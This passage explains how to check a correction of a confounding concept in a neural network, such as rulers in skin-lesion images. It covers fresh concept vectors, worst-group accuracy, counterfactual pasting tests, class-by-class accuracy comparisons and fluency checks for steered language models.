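For the first check, the designer computes a new vector from examples that were not used in the correction, preferably from another source. The designer then moves activations along this vector by the full distance between the two averages, not just a tiny step. In the example above, a full step from $u=0$ to $u=1$ shows the effect that does not appear in the slope.

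The result to expect from a new classifier depends on the correction method. RR-ClArC freezes the layers up to the chosen one, so a classifier will detect rulers there as well as before. Only the rulers' effect on the output should disappear. After P-ClArC, the designer should train the classifier on activations that have passed through the inserted step. If it still detects rulers, the later layers may detect them too. Using a small neural network instead of a linear classifier makes the test stricter.

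The next check is worst-group accuracy on test images that the designer did not use for tuning. It doesn't use a concept vector, so a badly chosen direction can't distort it, but it needs enough images in the smallest group. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 25 images and about 2 points with 400. This check also needs reliable labels for the confounder. If SpRAy supplied them, a person should check the labels of the minority groups.

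A low score doesn't prove that the network still uses the confounder, because the worst group may be difficult for other reasons. To check, the designer can add the confounder to some inputs, remove it from others, and see whether the outputs change. Suppose pasting a ruler into 100 photographs of harmless moles changed the network's answer to "melanoma" in 40 of them before the correction, and does so in 6 now. If pasting in a pen of the same size changes 5 answers, the correction worked; if the pen changes none, rulers still have a small effect. The designer should also test partly hidden rulers and unusual positions, since the network may still respond to rulers that look different from those in its training images.

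Some confounders are hard to edit. Gender cannot simply be pasted into a face, and a program that alters it may also change the hair. The designer can instead compare real photographs that match in other respects, or use an image generator and have a person inspect the results.

The last check is accuracy on cases unrelated to the complaint. An average over all classes can hide serious harm. If ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each lose 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The designer should therefore compare the old and new models class by class, starting with classes that may have a good reason to use the concept, as the digital clock class does with timestamps. Dreyer and colleagues found such classes by adding a timestamp to images and seeing which class logits rose most.

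For a steered language model, the equivalent check is to run ordinary prompts and see whether the text is still fluent and correct. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, stronger steering made the text less fluent. If a correction harms unrelated cases, the designer can reduce its strength, limit RR-ClArC to the affected classes, or compute a cleaner vector. After any of these changes, the designer has to run all the checks again.
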